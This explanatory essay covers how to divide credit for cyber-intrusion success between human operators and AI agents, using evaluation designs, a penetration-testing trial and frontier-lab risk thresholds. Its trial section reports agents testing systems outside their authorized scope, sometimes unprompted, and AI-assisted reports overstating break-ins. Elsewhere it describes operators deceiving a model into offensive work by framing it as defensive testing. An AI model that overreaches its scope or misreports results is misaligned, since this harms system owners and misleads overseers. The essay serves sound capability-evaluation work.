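# Attributing Credit for Intrusion Success Between Human Operators and AI Agents

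## The question and the four test conditions

Penetration testing means attacking a computer network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone else does. For most of its history, people did this work themselves with the help of scripts and scanners, but much of it is now done with language models. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience in *Beyond Automation*. Of these, 159 had used language models for penetration testing in the previous twelve months, and 86.8% of those users reported that a person still had to step in at some point.

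The attacker in a test is often an AI agent working with a person, which makes it hard to assign credit for success. Suppose an agent takes over a test network under a person's supervision. An evaluator advising on the model's release needs to know whether the model would have succeeded alone, whether the person would have, or whether it took both, because the advice differs in each case. If the model can succeed alone, anyone who can start it has the capability. If the person would have succeeded without it, withholding the model does little to prevent such attacks. If only the pair can succeed, the danger depends on who is using the model.

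### Agents, operators and targets

An agent is a language model that plans and runs a series of commands through tools, using the output of each to choose the next. The operator is the person who directs, supervises or assists the agent during an intrusion attempt. The operator may do little. In a trial that Yu and colleagues ran alongside their survey, all 20 people with access to an AI began by giving it the whole job, with an objective and limits on what it could touch, and intervened later.

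Many tests use capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), self-contained security puzzles in which the solver recovers a hidden string, the flag, and submits it as proof. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a 24-hour university contest with 17 such challenges, all newly written so that no published solution could help anyone. A cyber range is larger than a CTF challenge and simulates a whole network for testing multi-step intrusions. Yu and colleagues ran their trial on a range where only an outer zone was exposed to the outside, with the other networks behind it.

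In a capture-the-flag exercise, an attempt succeeds if it captures the flag. On an open-ended range, as Yu and colleagues point out, testers have to choose which paths to pursue, judge when the evidence supports a finding, and stay within the authorized scope. Evaluators must therefore define success in advance, such as control of one named machine within eight hours. Every success rate below assumes a goal of this kind, with the same targets and time limit in each condition.

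### The two-by-two layout

The operator is either present or absent, and so is the agent, which gives four conditions.

| | Agent absent | Agent present |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator absent** | Empty condition, p0 | Agent-alone condition, pA |
| **Operator present** | Human-alone condition, pH | Team condition, pHA |

Each p stands for a success rate, the fraction of attempts in that condition that reach the goal.

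Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend three of the four conditions (all but the empty one) as the minimum for any study of whether a model helps people do harm. Their human-alone participants keep web search, documentation and other ordinary resources, because removing these would lower pH and make the AI look more useful than it is. Without the agent-alone condition, an evaluator may conclude that the person and the model worked as partners when the person merely relayed what the model would have produced unaided.

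The agent-alone condition needs a definition of "alone", because a person still writes the first instruction, supplies the tools and names the target. Researchers can give every agent-alone run the same opening instruction and not intervene afterwards. If that instruction contains an expert's plan of attack, the condition includes a human operator's work.

The empty condition could mean an idle machine connected to the test network. Nothing happens in that case, so p0 is zero, and evaluators usually enter the zero without running the condition. But it could also mean whatever automation the other conditions share, and scripted scanners can make some progress unaided. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of penetration-testing agents, bars its agents from using end-to-end vulnerability scanners such as OpenVAS and Nessus, which run most of an assessment on their own. Where a trial allows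 such tools, the fair empty condition is a scanner on its default settings with nobody acting on the output. If success means control of a machine, p0 stays at zero because a scanner that only lists weaknesses takes over no machines, but p0 may well be above zero if success means finding a valid weakness.

### What the four rates measure

In an invented example, people alone succeed in 20% of attempts (pH = 0.20), the agent alone in 45% (pA = 0.45), and the team in 60% (pHA = 0.60), while p0 is zero.

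**AI uplift** is pHA minus pH, the amount the agent adds to a given person's success rate. In the example it is 0.40. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces several incompatible uses of the word, including any gain in human performance from AI access, help to malicious users, and the improvement of one model version over the last. It also notes that "uplift" suggests a gain, whereas a measured effect can be zero or negative. This is true of pHA minus pH as well. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio of the two rates, which is 3 in the example and becomes infinite when people alone never succeed. They treat an infinite ratio as a warning flag for a new capability.

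**The operator's increment** is pHA minus pA, what the person adds to a given agent. Here it is 0.15.

**The interaction contrast** is pHA − pH − pA + p0, the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. Here it is 0.60 − 0.20 − 0.45 + 0 = −0.05. The course notes *Statistical Modelling* define two factors as interacting if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The contrast measures this dependence as what the agent adds when a person is present (0.40) minus what it adds when nobody is (0.45). Swapping the roles of agent and operator gives the same number.

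A positive contrast means that each member is worth more with the other than without. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves the equivalent statement for information: the AI's signal is worth more to somebody who already has the human's signal than it is alone exactly when the two signals together are worth more than the sum of their solo values. Its example is a disease with a prevalence of 0.1% and two diagnosticians, one human and one AI, who each catch 70% of cases and raise false alarms in 1% of healthy patients. One positive verdict raises the probability of disease to only about 6.5%, which doesn't justify treatment if treatment requires, say, even odds. Two positive verdicts raise it to about 83% if the errors are independent. Each diagnostician therefore has value to the decision only when combined with the other. An intrusion has the same structure if it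 needs one step that only the person can perform and another that only the agent can.

A negative contrast often reflects overlap. If the person and the agent can both break into the easy targets, those targets count once in the team's rate and twice in the sum of the solo rates. The contrast is also the one quantity here that depends on p0. Let a scripted scanner succeed in 10% of attempts in the invented example, and the contrast moves from −0.05 to +0.05. Since p0 cannot fall below zero, assuming that it is zero always gives the lowest interaction the other three rates allow. (The sign can also change when an evaluator compares ratios instead of differences.)

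**Synergy** means that the team outperforms both the human alone and the agent alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) writes this as two inequalities and shows that whether both hold depends on the ability of either member to identify and correct the other's errors. The size of the synergy is the team's rate minus the better solo rate. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) measures this for stock-ordering decisions, where teams scored 0.534 on average against 0.484 for the better solo benchmark, a difference of about 0.05. In the invented example the difference is 0.15, so the pair has synergy despite a negative interaction contrast. This is possible because beating the better member is easier than beating the sum of both.

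**Negative complementarity** is the opposite case, in which the team does worse than the better of its two members working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better member. Those experiments predate today's agents, and in nearly all of them a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the averages are a poor guide to intrusions in late 2026. In one experiment the paper describes, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the team with 69%. On bird photographs the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. The team's uplift over the person alone was larger for the hotel reviews, 14 percentage points against 9, even though the person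 made the AI's result worse there.

Campagner and colleagues found a related effect in seven clinical case studies. They call it a "dominance trap", in which a strong advantage for the algorithm can gradually reduce the human correction that synergy depends on.

### Factorial designs, ablations and AI-access trials

A factorial design runs every cell of the layout, so an evaluator can estimate all the quantities just defined. An ablation starts with a working team and removes one component. Comparing results with and without the agent gives the uplift, and the same comparison for the operator gives the increment.

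Two ablations of the same team do not divide its success between the members, however. In the invented example the uplift and the increment sum to 0.55, while the team's whole advantage over the empty condition is 0.60. The gap is the interaction contrast again:

(pHA − pH) + (pHA − pA) − (pHA − p0) = pHA − pH − pA + p0

The two ablations count part of the success twice when the interaction is positive and leave part of it out when the interaction is negative. Ablating one member at a time never tests the condition with neither member present, so the size of the overcount or undercount depends on the value the evaluator assumes for p0.

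An ablation also has to remove one component and leave the rest unchanged. *Big Enough to Break Out* tests two versions of a system called PentestGPT, each with and without an added memory component. Within each version, that comparison isolates the memory's effect. One version keeps a human in the loop and runs on the model Kimi K2.5, while the other is autonomous and runs on Claude Opus 4.8. The versions also differ in system design, so comparing them can't isolate the human's effect. The paper therefore treats comparisons between versions as descriptions of changed capability and makes no claim about the cause.

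The most common design has only two conditions, the human alone and the human with the agent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls this an AI evaluation RCT, in which researchers randomly assign people to have access to an AI or not and compare the results. This design estimates uplift well but doesn't measure pA or p0, and the division of credit depends heavily on pA. The table below, again with invented numbers, keeps the trial's results fixed at pH = 0.20 and pHA = 0.60, sets p0 to zero, and varies only pA, the agent's success rate alone.

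| Agent alone (pA) | AI uplift | Operator's increment | Interaction contrast | Team against the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.35 | Synergy |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.05 | Synergy |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.30 | Negative complementarity |

An AI-access trial would show the same uplift in all three rows. In the first row, the agent is nearly harmless without a person. In the last, the agent does better without the person, so an evaluator who took the team's 60% as the model's limit would underestimate it.

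Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, raise the same objection to studies that compare people with and without AI. A gain may come from real collaboration, or from people adopting answers the AI already had. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then in conversation with one of two older models whose solo accuracy on each question was known. People improved on their solo performance even on questions the model could not solve alone, which copying cannot explain. In a second data set, where people saw fixed AI advice and could not reply to it, teams did worse than people alone on every item the AI got wrong. Average gains looked good in both data sets despite this difference, which is a reason for intrusion trials to record agent-alone results for each target as well as overall.

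A study can also omit the condition in which people work without AI. Tang and colleagues gave autonomous agents the same challenges as human teams that had an AI assistant, and the best agent would have placed second among the teams. This comparison is only loose evidence of what a person adds to an agent, because the agents and the assistant were different systems. The study doesn't measure uplift, because the researchers assigned nobody to work without AI.

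### Why a share of commands is not a share of credit

As a shortcut, an evaluator could use the logs to count the commands that the human and the AI agent each typed, then split the credit in proportion, without running extra conditions.

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic estimated that its model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a campaign against roughly 30 organizations. In one sequence the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. But the operators chose the targets, convinced the model that it was doing defensive testing, and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation. The campaign could not have happened without somebody doing those things, so on one reading the operators deserve credit for the whole outcome despite doing only 10 to 20% of the work. The same split is also consistent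 with operators who approved steps without real review and whose role any novice could have filled.

Counts also depend on the unit. An intruder broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) reports 1,088 prompts from a single operator and 5,317 commands executed by AI, about five per prompt. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* cites the security firm Gambit Security's finding that one of the two AI tools ran around 75% of the commands sent to government computers. Neither figure measures how far the intruder would have got without the tools. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 human interventions in traces with 106,593 log records, roughly one for every 94, but the same agent never got past the outer zone of the network in its one run without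 a person.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin described the underlying problem in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay first printed in 1974 (Lewontin, 2006). If two men lay bricks for a wall, he writes, counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of their contributions. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is absurd. Counting works only where the causes act independently. When an operator picks the next target and the agent writes the code, their contributions are not independent, so counting what each did cannot divide the credit between them.

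Lewontin also warned that the result of such an analysis depends on the particular mix of causes in the sample. An uplift measured with students is therefore established only for students, and a new model changes the operator's increment even if the operator has learned nothing.

His argument rules out dividing credit for a single break-in into shares for the person and the machine, but it doesn't invalidate the differences between conditions, because those compare success rates over many attempts. If the interaction contrast is zero, the uplift and the increment add up to the team's whole advantage, and the evaluator can credit each member separately, as in counting bricks. If it isn't zero, some of the success belongs to the pairing, and dividing that part requires a rule that someone must choose and defend. One such rule is the Shapley value, which averages each member's contribution over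 every order in which the members could have joined.

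## A penetration-testing trial with all three conditions

The trial by Yu and colleagues, published in November 2026, tested people alone, the agent alone and the two together on the same network. The average team scored lower than the agent alone, but most teams got into parts of the network that the agent never reached.

### Design

The researchers recruited 40 people and paid each 1,000 yuan, about $150. They graded everyone's penetration-testing experience from résumés and project records, then paired people with similar backgrounds, using experience with language models as a secondary criterion. Within each pair, they randomly assigned one person to work with an AI and the other to work without one. Each arm had three people with extensive professional experience, ten with sustained independent practice, six with an established hands-on record and one with some project experience, so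 the results provide almost no evidence about novices.

People in the AI arm used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model run commands on a computer, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), ranks that model first among open-source models on cybersecurity tasks. It scored 88.1 on CyberGym, a benchmark built on real software vulnerabilities. TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that this was higher than any rival with a listed score. To check that the model had not already seen the test network, Yu and colleagues gave it the scenario's exact name and asked six questions about details they had withheld, and it answered none correctly.

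For the agent-alone condition, they ran the same configuration once, with the same testing budget and no person steering it.

The network had four zones. The outer zone, the DMZ ("demilitarized zone"), held the public-facing machines. An attacker could reach the other three, the office, operations and core networks, only by first taking over a machine in the DMZ. Participants received one entry address and a statement of what they were authorized to test. They had eight hours and had to discover everything else themselves.

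### How findings became scores

Participants submitted reports instead of capturing flags. Reviewers extracted candidate findings from the reports, each consisting of a claimed weakness and the evidence for it. A candidate counted only if the weakness was real, the report demonstrated its impact, and no other finding already covered it. Two security experts judged each candidate independently. If they disagreed, a third expert reviewed the case and the group settled it by discussion and majority vote.

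Without the experts' checks, the AI arm would have received credit for some break-ins that never happened. The experts rejected 25.5% of the 411 candidates from people with AI and about 19% of the 139 from people without it. One AI-assisted report described a suspected password-reset flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had reset a password or logged in. Another attributed stolen credentials to the wrong machine.

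Each accepted finding earned points according to its severity. Based on the published totals, findings rated High or Critical earned about 5.8 points on average, and less serious ones earned about 2. The experts' independent severity ratings matched on 115 of the 128 distinct findings, so disagreement over severity is unlikely to explain large differences in score.

This kind of score increases with the number and severity of findings but does not directly account for where in the network they are, so an attacker can score well without leaving the DMZ. Yu and colleagues therefore also recorded which machines and services each participant had findings on, and whether any were internal. They used screen recordings and the agent's logs to count overreach, meaning testing actions against systems outside the authorized scope.

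### Results by outcome

Scores and counts are averages, not success rates, but the same subtractions give the uplift and the operator's increment.

| Outcome | Human alone (20 people) | Team (20 people) | Agent alone (1 run) | AI uplift | Operator's increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 | +39.20 | −10.05 |
| Mean number of accepted findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 | +9.7 | −6.7 |
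| Attempts with a finding on internal assets | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 1 | +0.50 | +0.65 |
| Attempts with any overreach | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 1 of 1 | +0.65 | −0.25 |
| Overreach actions in total | 8 | 505 | 73 | | |
| Overreach actions per attempt | 0.4 | 25.25 | 73 | +24.85 | −47.75 |

The uplift in score is large and widespread. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the AI had both a higher score and more findings. But the best score in the trial, 158, came from someone working without AI, while the best team scored 135. People working alone also made 16 distinct findings that no team made, ten of them rated High and one Critical. The two groups of 20 together made 120 of the 128 distinct findings, so the other eight came only from the agent's single run.

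The teams scored lower than the agent alone, so the operator's increment in score is negative, a case of negative complementarity. The agent led because it had more findings. It earned about 3.5 points per finding, compared with 4.3 for the teams and 4.8 for people alone, so its typical finding was less serious.

The sign reverses for depth of access. All 40 participants gained a foothold in the DMZ, and the agent also made substantial progress there. The conditions differed in getting from the DMZ to the internal networks. Thirteen teams did so, compared with three people working alone, and the agent alone did not. The teams therefore showed synergy on this measure. If the empty condition is zero, the interaction contrast also changes sign, from −36.80 points on score to +0.50 on internal access.

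An evaluator who had chosen score as the only outcome would have concluded that operators held the agent back. Choosing internal access instead would have led to the opposite conclusion from the same eight hours of work, even though both measurements would be accurate. Internal access is probably the better guide to dangerous capability, because the damage an intruder can do depends more on which systems they control than on how many weaknesses they can list.

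The AI seems to have changed how often people reached the internal networks much more than how far they went afterwards. Among those who got in, people working alone had findings on an average of 8.00 assets and teams on 7.77, though the 8.00 is uncertain because only three people working alone got in. Among those who didn't, the averages were 1.59 and 1.86. The overall averages, 2.55 and 5.70, differ mainly because a much larger share of the teams got in.

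Giving a person the agent sharply increased overreach, measured as out-of-scope actions, while adding a person to the agent appears to have reduced it in most cases. The agent alone recorded 73 out-of-scope actions. Sixteen of the 20 teams recorded fewer, and the median team recorded 5.5. The other four teams recorded between 85 and 133 each and produced 87% of the teams' total. In the accompanying survey, 142 of the 167 respondents wanted a person to stay involved even if a model could do all the technical work, most often to control risk and scope. The trial partly supports their view, although a person was present in all 15 team runs that went out of scope.

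### How operators changed the agent's course

During its solo run, the agent kept working on SeaCMS, a web application in the outer zone. It accumulated its 22 findings and never moved further in. Participant A10 also began with SeaCMS. When progress stalled, A10 told the agent to go back to a different application, GoFinance, and the agent entered the internal network from there. Of the 13 teams that got inside, 12 entered through GoFinance.

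This may explain why the increment has opposite signs on the two outcomes. An agent that stays on one application can keep collecting minor findings, each of which adds points, whereas moving it elsewhere gives up some of those points for a chance to reach the interior. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the team average also includes some runs that simply went badly, one of which scored 12.

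Operators also decided when to stop. When A12's agent reported that it had exhausted the attack paths it could see, A12 told it to continue and then to look more widely. The agent then gained another foothold and reached internal machines. A13's agent similarly reported that no viable opportunities remained, but A13 accepted this, and testing ended with the agent still outside the internal networks. A13 did not help the agent get any deeper, so an evaluator who saw only that run might have concluded that operators make no difference.

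Other interventions drew on the operator's knowledge. A06 stopped a slow password-guessing attempt and sent the agent to other targets. A19 noticed that an exploit was taking longer than it should and asked why. The agent found the fault, changed its approach and took full control of an internal machine. The agent also corrected an operator, pointing out that A17 had misread some routing information.

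Directing the agent to a workable entry point was not always enough to get in through it. Two of the three people who got inside without AI used the network's gateway, but no team succeeded by that route. A08 directed the agent to the gateway and the attempt failed, though the agent later got in through GoFinance.

The agent kept its current direction after 65.3% of the 1,131 interventions that Yu and colleagues coded, switched to another after 31.0%, and added a new direction while keeping the old one after 3.6%. It changed direction after 44.5% of interventions in which the operator set a target, method or priority, or imposed a limit, compared with 16.1% of all others.

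The number of interventions correlates strongly with score across the 20 teams (rank correlation 0.70), but this is weak evidence that intervening helps. A run that is going well produces more discoveries for the operator to respond to, which alone could create the correlation. Individual runs also vary a great deal. A19 scored 135 with 83 interventions, while A01 scored 126 with 27, though A01's agent processed about three times as much text.

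Some operators made the overreach worse. A03's agent offered several options, including testing a network outside the authorized scope, and A03 selected that one. The agent treated the selection as permission and continued even after recognizing that the original authorization did not include the network. A13 gave up early on the attack but explicitly forbade out-of-scope targets, and the agent left them alone. A14's agent found a subnet outside the scope and tested it without being told to.

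### Limits of the comparison

The trial randomly assigned people only to the human-alone and team arms. This gives good grounds for attributing the 39-point uplift to the AI, at least for people like these on a network like this one. The operator's increment depends on the agent's solo run, which was outside the randomization. Each operator also wrote an opening instruction, so part of the increment could come from the wording of that first message rather than anything the operator did later. The trial also didn't randomize whether operators persisted or gave up, so the contrast between A12 and A13 shows how an operator can matter, but not how much operators matter on average.

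The single agent run is the most serious weakness. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, explain that penetration-testing agents make long chains of model calls, in which small variations can grow into very different outcomes. One run is therefore rarely representative, and they recommend repeating runs and reporting the mean and standard deviation. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured this variation by running each of four older models 100 times against one unchanging target. The models fully succeeded in between 25 and 85 of their 100 runs. GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different strategies and succeeded 56 times, so a single run would have been almost as likely to fail as to succeed.

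Newer models also vary between runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack against a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so a single run would probably have failed.

The agent scored 76, well inside the teams' range of 12 or lower to 135, so a second solo run could easily have scored below the team average and made the increment on score positive. The result on depth is no firmer, since an agent that got inside as often as the teams did would still fail about one run in three. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and models together can make progress that is difficult for either alone. The evidence that it is difficult for people alone is good, because 17 of 20 failed to get inside, but the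 evidence for the agent alone is a single failed run.

Repetition also affects the comparison of coverage. The team arm's 104 distinct findings came from 20 attempts, so comparing them with the 22 from one solo run would be unfair. Conde and colleagues recommend merging the findings of repeated runs and scoring them as one campaign, since different runs explore different paths. The right comparison would be with 20 solo runs merged this way. The eight findings unique to the agent's one run suggest that 20 merged runs might produce other findings the teams missed.

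The trial used one network, and nearly every successful team entered it through the same application. The depth the operator added may therefore largely reflect one decision, whether to switch from SeaCMS to GoFinance. If SeaCMS, where the agent first focused, had been the way in, the agent might have reached the interior without help.

The trial also used only one model, and stronger ones exist. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Yu and colleagues used a different network, so we can't infer from these results how either model would perform on it. But if an agent always succeeds alone, pA is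 1, and the operator's increment on that outcome can only be zero or negative.

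## Choosing the counterfactual baseline for misuse and autonomy judgments

Yu and colleagues measured a 39-point uplift by comparing people who had an AI with people who had none. The result is good evidence of what AI adds to experienced testers, but weaker evidence of what one particular model adds, because people who couldn't get that model could have used another.

Every contribution is a difference from a baseline, the result under some alternative to what the evaluator tested. Which alternative to use depends on the decision. If a developer is deciding whether to release a model that criminals might misuse, the evaluator compares the team with the same person using whatever tools that person would otherwise have. If the concern is an agent that breaks into networks with nobody directing it, the evaluator compares the agent's success rate alone with the empty condition. To find out whether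 supervision helps, the evaluator compares the team with the agent alone.

Judgments about misuse and autonomy can differ for the same model. Suppose an expert takes over a test network in 95% of attempts without AI and 96% with it, while the agent alone succeeds in 90% (invented numbers). The model adds almost nothing to this expert's success rate, which is reassuring about misuse by experts. Its autonomy is alarming, however, because it succeeds nearly as often as the expert with no expert present. The reassurance about misuse also doesn't extend to novices, since a novice who started the agent and left it alone would succeed 90% of the time.

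### Which tools the person would otherwise have

The choice of baseline matters most in misuse comparisons. In the table below, which again uses invented numbers, people using a new model succeed in 60% of attempts in every row. The rows differ only in the tools those people would have had without the model.

| What the person has instead | Success rate without the new model | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
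| No AI and no web search | 0.08 | 0.52 | 7.5 |
| Web search and ordinary documentation | 0.20 | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| Last year's model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| The best open-weight model | 0.52 | 0.08 | 1.15 |

The top row gives the most dramatic result but is the least realistic, since hardly anyone attacks a network without looking things up. The human-alone condition usually allows web search, but search engines now show AI-written answers, which researchers have to either block or count as part of the baseline.

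Last year's model is closer to what many people would use. But if it refuses to help with attacks, or its developer has withdrawn it, a criminal can't use it that way. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and users can strip out its safeguards. The case that withholding the new model would prevent little is therefore strongest when the baseline is an open-weight model that the people in question could get running.

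Success rates can be equal even when cost or scale differs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding which capabilities need safeguards, tracks only risks that are "net new", meaning outcomes that nobody could achieve at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost without frontier AI. A model that matches the open-weight alternative's success rate at a tenth of the price has no uplift in the table, but the risk it creates might still be net new.

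The models being compared also need to be tested under the same conditions. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, on their highest settings and with the best supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from them. If an evaluator compares such a version with an older model whose safeguards are still on, the measured uplift includes the effect of removing the safeguards. To measure what the public release adds, the evaluator has to test the version the public will get.

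AI can add a lot even when the uplift over last year's model is small. In the table, last year's model added 0.20 over web search and the new model adds another 0.20, for a total uplift of 0.40.

### For and against a fixed historical baseline

The main argument for fixing the baseline at a past date is that small increases add up. Suppose five successive models raise the intrusion success rate from 20% to 60%, eight points at a time, and a developer strengthens its safeguards only if a new model adds at least ten points to the best one already available. No release triggers the rule, although the success rate has tripled. With the baseline fixed at the original 20%, the second model triggers it by reaching 36%. A fixed baseline also stops developers from using each other's releases as an excuse not to strengthen their safeguards.

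A historical baseline gets harder to reproduce every year because software changes, old weaknesses get fixed, and participants' habits shift. Almost everyone in Yu and colleagues' survey already used language models for penetration testing. People who have come to rely on AI may do worse without it than similar people did before it existed, which would inflate the measured uplift.

A fixed baseline can also mislead a developer about what withholding a model would achieve. If the open-weight model in the table is freely available, withholding the new one lowers the success rate from 60% to 52%, regardless of what people could do in 2021. Once every new model easily exceeds the old baseline, the threshold no longer distinguishes the more dangerous ones.

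I think a fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a capability needs safeguards at all, and a current baseline is better for judging how much one developer's safeguards can accomplish.

OpenAI uses both in roughly this way. Several of its capability thresholds refer to a past year, but the safeguards that follow can depend on what other developers have done. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

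### What the policy thresholds compare

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capability as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capability as opening unprecedented ones, so the two thresholds rest on different comparisons. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

| Threshold | What it requires | Comparison |
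|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | The same novices with unlimited access to 2021 tools |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production cycle "without human intervention" | Expert uplift with no stated baseline, or the agent alone |
| Cybersecurity, High | Removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | No stated baseline |
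| Cybersecurity, Critical | Exploits for many hardened systems "without human intervention", or novel attacks from only a high-level goal | The agent alone |
| AI self-improvement, High | The equivalent of a strong research assistant for every OpenAI researcher | The same researchers in 2024 |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast | The agent alone, or the pace of 2024 |

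Only the High biological threshold fully specifies a misuse comparison, including a type of person, a set of tools and a date. A trial could test it with two groups of novices.

The High cyber threshold is harder to fit into the two-by-two layout. A bottleneck might be the number of skilled attackers. An expert who succeeds equally often with and without an agent gets zero uplift per attempt, but if that expert can supervise fifty agents at once, the bottleneck is gone. The threshold also leaves open when a bottleneck has to be "existing". On a literal reading, a second model with the same abilities would remove nothing, because the first had already removed the bottleneck. OpenAI doesn't apply the threshold that way. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating.

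Meta took a different approach in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, which OpenAI credits as an influence on its own criteria. Meta reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, such as the automated, end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network. This scenario describes an autonomous outcome, but the word "uniquely" adds a counterfactual condition. An equally capable alternative could therefore keep a model below Meta's top level, whereas an agent with this capability meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold whether or not other tools can do the same.

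### When either member would have succeeded alone

"Uniquely enable" is close to the but-for test in law, under which something causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. If two developers release equally capable models in the same month, neither model uniquely enables an attack, even though the attack would not have happened if neither model had been released.

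The same thing happens when an operator and an agent take over a network together, but each would certainly have succeeded alone. Then pH, pA and pHA are all 1, so the uplift and the operator's increment are both zero. If p0 is also zero, none of the credit for the success is assigned.

Both zeros are still correct as predictions, because removing only the agent or only the operator would not have prevented the break-in. But they aren't evidence that either one has little capability.

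In their 2004 paper *Responsibility and Blame*, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure degrees of responsibility. They find the smallest number of other things, k, that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question. The cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), and anything that isn't a cause gets zero. When a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter has degree 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five votes have to switch before any other single vote becomes decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6.

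When the operator and agent could each have succeeded alone, a single change, removing one of them, makes the outcome depend on the other. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which is more sensible than zero.

The measure does less well on a mixed set of targets. In this invented example, the team breaks into 70 targets out of 100.

| Who could break in | Targets | Counted in the uplift | Counted in the increment | Operator's degree | Agent's degree |
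|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | 30 | No | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The operator but not the agent | 10 | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| The agent but not the operator | 20 | Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| Only the two together | 10 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The uplift is 30 targets and the increment 20, but the ten that needed both members count in each, so the but-for test finds a cause for only 40 of the 70. Adding up the degrees of responsibility gives the operator 35 and the agent 45, a total of 80. The excess comes from the ten targets that needed both members, where each gets full responsibility. That is reasonable if the aim is to say how much each one mattered, but it means that degrees of responsibility are not shares of a total. (The Shapley value splits those ten equally and does add up to 70.)

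The degree also depends on how the evaluator describes the situation, even when the intrusion itself is the same. Suppose an agent consists of 64 copies of a model working in parallel, and the operator or any one of the copies could have succeeded alone. If the evaluator counts the agent as a single cause, the operator's degree is 1/2. If the evaluator counts each copy separately, all 64 must be removed before the operator becomes decisive, so the operator's degree falls to 1/65.

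The calculation is also difficult in practice because it requires knowing which row each target belongs in. Evaluators can only estimate that by running both solo conditions repeatedly on the same targets. Those runs already give them the solo rates they need to make a decision about misuse or autonomy.

### How OpenAI applied the Critical threshold to Astra

Overdetermination is not a problem for the Critical cyber threshold, which depends on what the agent can do alone. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that threshold. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had, making it the first OpenAI model to do so.

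The most relevant evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Human experts normally steer this kind of research by suggesting ideas, choosing where to look and calling the agent back from dead ends. OpenAI barred its experts from doing any of this and let them only supervise for safety and check results. Astra received a goal, the targets' source code and builds, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents.

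In the operating system test, Astra took no more than 12 hours to find previously unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened configuration and use one to gain higher privileges. In the browser test, it produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build lacked some of the production version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

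These tests have no human-alone condition, and the threshold doesn't need one. It is less clear whether the results cover "many hardened real-world critical systems", as the threshold requires. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 further challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that some of Astra's successes affected browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's framework allows for holistic judgment in such cases, so the success rate alone did not determine the rating.

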